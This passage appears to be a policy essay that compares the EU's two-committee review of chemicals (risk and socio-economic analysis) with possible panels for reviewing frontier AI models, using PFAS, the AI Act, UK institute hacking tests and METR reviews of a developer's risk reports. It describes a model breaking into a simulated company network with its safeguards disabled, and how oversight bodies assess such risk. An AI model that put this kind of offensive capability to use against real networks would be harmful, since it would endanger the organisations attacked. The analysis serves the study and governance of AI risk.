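The judgments are also the best evidence that the expert opinions have worked as a check. Sweden and the Parliament could both use reservations that the committees had published. If Commission officials had done the analysis internally, as they did before REACH, outsiders would have had much less to work with. But publication matters more here than the number of committees, because a single committee that published its doubts would have given the courts the same material.

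### Which problems come from having two committees?

The most common complaint is that the process is slow. The European Court of Auditors found the EU's procedures for regulating PFAS complex, lengthy and poorly suited to the problem. Euronews' *EU has failed to curb harmful 'forever chemicals', auditors warn* (2026) reported the findings the day before SEAC adopted its final opinion. The audit did not examine the economic impact of restrictions, so it cannot show whether SEAC's analysis is worth the time it takes.

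In the PFAS case, SEAC finished eight and a half months after RAC, although the law envisages a gap of about three. The order of the two opinions can explain roughly that much delay at most, and part of it went on a public consultation that a single committee would probably have held too. In other cases, much of the delay came after the committees had finished. For PFHxA, the committees took about two years, and the Commission and the member states then took almost three more to adopt the restriction. On authorisations, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to decide, almost five times the legal limit, and called this maladministration, according to EEB's *EU delayed bans for dangerous chemicals*. Merging RAC and SEAC would not shorten these later stages.

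Workload is a related problem. A dossier covering 10,000 substances goes to the same committee members as one covering a single plasticiser. The chromium trioxide ruling added to the workload because companies that had relied on the group permit began to apply separately. In 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on chromium(VI) compounds that could replace the individual permits. Two committees need more experts than one, and cooperation between their rapporteurs reduces but cannot eliminate the overlap in their work.

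Critics also object that the committees depend on data from the companies they are judging. ECHA replies that applicants should bear the cost of proving their case and that the committees check the figures. This is reasonable as long as the authorities are willing to refuse when the proof is poor, and the two court cases show that the Commission was not always willing. The shortage of data also extends well beyond applications, and no arrangement of committees can fix it. REACH rests on the principle of "no data, no market", under which companies must supply safety information before they sell a chemical. The European Court of Auditors concluded that this principle has largely remained theory for PFAS.

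The objection that benefits are easier to price than harms is more relevant to the division. A company can document its profits to the euro, while the harm from a persistent chemical may appear decades later in people nobody is tracking. Giving economics its own committee could make this imbalance worse, because the committee produces a separate opinion in which the priced items stand out. SEAC says it does not treat an unpriced harm as zero, and the PFAS case supports this. It backed a broad ban although nobody can reliably put a total on the damage PFAS will do. The problem is greater for small authorisations, where a precise-looking ratio of benefits to risks can make the result seem more certain than the exposure data justify.

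Industry complains that the system regulates too much and leaves companies unsure what they may sell. Businesses in the eight added sectors have a fair grievance, since they had little time to put their case and, as the National Law Review noted, the last consultation was a survey form that limited what they could submit. SEAC responded by recommending a temporary exemption, which protects these businesses from a ban that nobody has justified but also lets them continue emitting without a detailed review of the emissions. On the broader complaint of overregulation, ECHA estimated in 2021 that the restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020 would cost about €0.5 billion a year and bring health benefits of about €2.1 billion. ECHA was assessing its own work, largely with forecasts made before the restrictions took effect, but even if the true costs were twice as high and the benefits half as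 large, the two would be about equal.

Enforcement is a separate weakness. A third of member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors. If nobody checks compliance, a restriction may achieve far less than RAC calculated and cost far less than SEAC estimated, even if both opinions were sound.

The auditors want the Commission to speed up the decision on PFAS by 2027 and to streamline its procedures for harmful PFAS by 2029. The second task became harder in April 2026, when the Commission dropped the comprehensive revision of REACH promised in its 2020 chemicals strategy. The new law on ECHA would not replace that revision, because it leaves the restriction and authorisation procedures unchanged.

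## Has anyone proposed this for AI, and would it work?

No published proposal for reviewing AI appears to name RAC and SEAC as its template. Several writers have compared AI rules with REACH, criticised EU law for ignoring the benefits of AI, or asked whether governments should approve AI models as they approve medicines. None suggested that one expert body should assess the risk and another the benefits. Any case for copying the two committees must therefore be inferred from how chemicals review and AI review each work.

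### The nearest proposals

Leigh Dodds, a specialist in open data, compared AI regulation with REACH in a blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020). Dodds called the comparison a thought experiment and drew on the first stage of REACH, in which companies register a substance and supply safety data. REACH also encourages companies that register the same substance to share test results, which reduces animal testing. Dodds suggested that makers of well-defined AI applications, such as facial recognition or driverless cars, could register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share data. The post does not mention ECHA's committees. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a paper on registering AI models as a governance tool, cites ECHA's guide to REACH.

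Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, for leaving out benefits. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. Ebers argued that nobody can say which risks are acceptable without also counting what people gain from a system and what they lose if it goes unused. For example, some medical AI systems are more accurate than simpler ones, but their makers cannot fully explain the outputs. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify such a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off.

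CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported Ebers's research. Ebers's criticism of the Act is a little too broad, because Article 7 requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list. But that decision covers a whole category of uses, and Ebers is right that the Act has no similar step for individual systems. Ebers proposed fixing this through guidelines, standards and codes of practice, without a new committee.

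Proposals for drug-style approval take benefits into account, but within a single regime. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Congress in 2023 that AI needed something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), "balancing risks and benefit". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined the FDA as a model, including its rule that developers must demonstrate safety and efficacy at successive approval gates. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell asked whether such a system would suit frontier AI (the most advanced models). They defined approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to stop the product, and argued that this power gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would. They found that AI lacks several conditions that make the system work for drugs, but did not conclude that approval regulation for AI was impossible.

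*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) comes closest to SEAC's task. It describes three ways to set an acceptable level of risk: looking at the risks people already take, copying other industries, and comparing costs with benefits. Few regulators appear to have compared costs with benefits systematically. Maritime regulators, for instance, estimated the benefits of aviation from company revenues, calculated the ratio of those benefits to aviation deaths, and applied that ratio to ships. The paper warns that there may be no other industry whose benefits can fairly be compared with those of AI.

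### Who reviews AI models now

In current practice, outside experts examine risk, and the developer usually decides whether to release the model.

| Arrangement | Who assesses risk | Who weighs benefits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer and the Commission's AI Office, which a scientific panel can alert | No separate body | The developer, but the Commission can intervene |
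| UK tests of OpenAI's models, late 2026 | OpenAI, with a government institute testing hacking ability | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Anthropic, with METR checking its argument | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The AI Act's scientific panel is the nearest equivalent to RAC. The Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then evaluate the model and demand safeguards or its withdrawal. Unlike RAC, which gives an opinion on every restriction dossier it receives, the panel need not give one before a model's release. The Act also has no second panel to estimate what society would lose if the Commission withdrew a model.

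The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. The model had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took AISI five months to build and had no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168. A misconfiguration had given it some extra access at the start. AISI (2026) stresses that it had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public version.

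In REACH terms, AISI measured something closer to hazard than to risk. Its tests established what the model can do, but not how likely an attack is once safeguards and access limits are in place, which RAC would also have to estimate. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" on its own scale if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating and released it in mid-November, and AISI published its supporting results on 1 December. AISI's mission, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks", so an opinion on the benefits of release was outside its task.

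METR, a nonprofit, reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. Like RAC, it checks evidence from a party with an interest in the result. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

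Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the November review. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), it could have vetoed publication of a lighter review in October, though it made no redactions. A company that applies for a REACH authorisation can ask ECHA to keep business secrets confidential, but it cannot veto RAC's opinion.

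### An illustrative two-panel review

Suppose a government set up two panels to review new frontier models. This design and all its figures are invented.

| Body | Its questions |
|---|---|
| Risk panel | What can the model do, how well do the safeguards hold, and how likely and severe is the remaining harm? |
| Benefits panel | What would this release add to what people already have, and what would a delay or a stricter safeguard cost? |
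| Minister | Is the remaining risk acceptable for that benefit, and on what conditions? |

The benefits panel values a release at €100 million. The feared catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, equivalent to 200,000 deaths at €5 million a life. Dividing the benefit by the harm gives a break-even probability of 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe is less likely than that, the release's benefit exceeds its expected harm.

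The risk panel reports that the probability lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is then between €1 million and €1 billion, so the benefit could be a hundred times the harm or a tenth of it. A more accurate estimate of the benefit would hardly help, because even doubling the benefit only moves the break-even probability to 1 in 5,000, which is still well inside the range.

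The minister might ask the risk panel for a single best estimate. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected harm of €500 million and a case for refusal. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold step counts equally, is about 1 in 32,000, which gives an expected harm of €32 million and a case for release. The panel would in effect decide the case by choosing how to average, so it should report the whole range and say how much weight it gives each part. If it thought only the two ends were possible, the case for release would fail once the pessimistic end had more than about a 10% chance of being right.

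A safeguard could change the choice. If one costs €20 million and cuts the probability of disaster tenfold, the benefit falls to €80 million and the worst-case probability falls to 1 in 10,000. At that probability the expected harm is €100 million, so the minister risks an average loss of €20 million instead of a much larger one. A government might still reasonably refuse a small chance of catastrophe for a modest gain, because an average gives the same weight to 200,000 deaths in one disaster as to 200,000 deaths spread over centuries.

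### Would separation protect the risk findings?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why risk findings might need protection. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it contained confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk under review, but readers cannot check the conclusion without that evidence.

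The company's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in it. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress. In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, argued days later in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it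 expected from future models.

A public panel with a legal right to data could decide for itself what to publish, but a single independent body could have the same independence and legal powers. The argument for two panels is that people who must also defend the economic value of a release have a reason to understate its risk. Governments, like companies, can face this conflict. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the technology industry. There is no sign that this affected the cyber tests, but separate panels would make such influence easier to detect.

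Two opinions would also show the trade-off between risk and benefit. When OpenAI releases a model that it rates "Critical", outsiders can read about the danger and the safeguards, but no independent body tells them what the release is worth. A benefits panel would have to put an estimate in writing and defend it. The panel might rely on revenue, which is easy to measure but, as in the authorisation cases, overstates the benefit when a rival could take over the sales. Other benefits, such as a future medical discovery, may be as hard to estimate as the risk of catastrophe.

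### Models change faster than opinions

RAC has nine months to give an opinion on a restriction, and the PFAS opinions took years. AI models can improve substantially in less time. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had for the first time broken into an earlier simulated network, which was small and weakly defended. By December, two models had beaten a much harder one, Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Testing a model can be quick, since AISI needed only four days for GPT-6.2 Astra, but building a useful test takes longer.

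The panels could save time by reviewing a class of models together and writing a new opinion only when a new model has capabilities they have not already considered. They would need a clear definition of the class. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, but Ebers points to research suggesting that smaller models can be just as risky. DEHP is the same molecule in every factory, but Carpenter and Ezell note that users can change a model's risks after approval by training it further or connecting it to other software.

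REACH also reviews chemicals use by use, which would be difficult for an AI model that can do thousands of tasks. For most chemicals, the harmful property is separate from the useful one. DEHP, for example, can damage fertility, but that is not what makes it soften plastic. By contrast, an AI model's ability to find security flaws helps defenders repair a network and attackers break into it. The two panels would often study the same ability, and their conclusions would depend on whether attackers or defenders benefited first. They could still recommend something like a derogation, such as giving security teams access before the public.

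Some risks also arise before a model is released. Thieves could steal it, and METR's November reviews concerned Anthropic's internal use of AI for research. A review that starts when a company asks to launch a product would come too late for these risks. REACH is a better precedent here than a simple sales licence, because a company needs authorisation to use a listed substance in its own factory.

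### Harm that nobody can quantify

Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have long records of how often this happens. Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators of frontier AI may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can list, and may fail to imagine others. They compare this with bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against adopting the strictest rule simply because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

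METR found that catastrophic risk was "low", but a benefits panel could do little with that word alone. In the invented example, a risk of 1 in 100,000 would justify the release and a risk of 1 in 1,000 would not, yet many people would call both low. Developers use dangerous capabilities as a stand-in for harm, much as RAC uses emissions of persistent chemicals, but capabilities have no common unit, like the kilogram, that an economist could price. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists better quantitative risk assessment as a research priority, partly because it would reduce the need for large safety margins.

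A separate risk panel could still help by stating publicly that no defensible number exists. The benefits panel could then report the break-even probability, and the minister would have to decide under uncertainty, without a precise ratio to cite as justification. This would be more honest than a single report with a guess hidden in its calculations, but the hardest part of the decision would remain.

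Chemicals offer a closer parallel than medicines when harm falls on people who never chose the product. A patient who takes a drug bears most of its risks and receives most of its benefits. But people who drink water containing PFAS may never have bought the rain jackets or other products made with them, and a hospital can suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack without using AI. SEAC already considers who gains and who loses, as it did with the cashiers exposed to bisphenol A. Such analysis has limits, however, when fundamental rights are at stake. Ebers argues that an activity either violates a right or does not, and that even immense harm to individuals can be dismissed when effects are added up across society. A benefits panel should therefore not treat unlawful discrimination, for example, as a harm that enough profit could offset.

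### Experts and alternatives

Two panels would need more independent experts than a single panel, and even chemicals regulators have trouble finding them. The Commission proposed requiring every member state to nominate two candidates for each ECHA committee. The Council of the EU says this was among the most debated parts of the proposal, and the July 2026 text requires only one candidate.

In AI, the same specialists often work with regulators, evaluators and companies. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) has authors from the European AI Office, METR and Irregular, an AI security company, and one author declares a financial stake in Irregular. Such declarations are useful, but excluding everyone with industry ties might leave a panel without people who understand the models. AI could do some of the panel's work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already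 includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model, though Claude is not independent of Anthropic.

The panels would also have to decide what counts as an alternative to a model. Alternatives could include the previous version, a rival's product, ordinary software, releasing the model only to selected users, and waiting six months for better safeguards. This choice can determine the outcome of the review. If an older and safer model already provides €90 million of the €100 million benefit in the invented example, the new release adds only €10 million, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 100,000.

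AI developers tend to use the comparison differently. Under REACH, it is used to find a safer option that would make a dangerous one unnecessary, whereas developers who assess marginal risk treat existing dangerous options as a reason to worry less about a new one. Under a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company considers how much dangerous capability a model adds to tools already available. Anthropic's August report also covers marginal risk, alongside absolute risk, as commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

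Both comparisons can be valid. Refusing a model does little good if criminals can download an equally capable one. But two developers could each cite the other's coming release to argue that their own model adds little risk. Both models would then pass, and nobody would have justified the combined risk. A risk panel would therefore have to report the total risk as well as the risk each model adds. The benefits panel would have to use the same baseline, because otherwise the minister would be comparing benefits measured against one alternative with risks measured against another.
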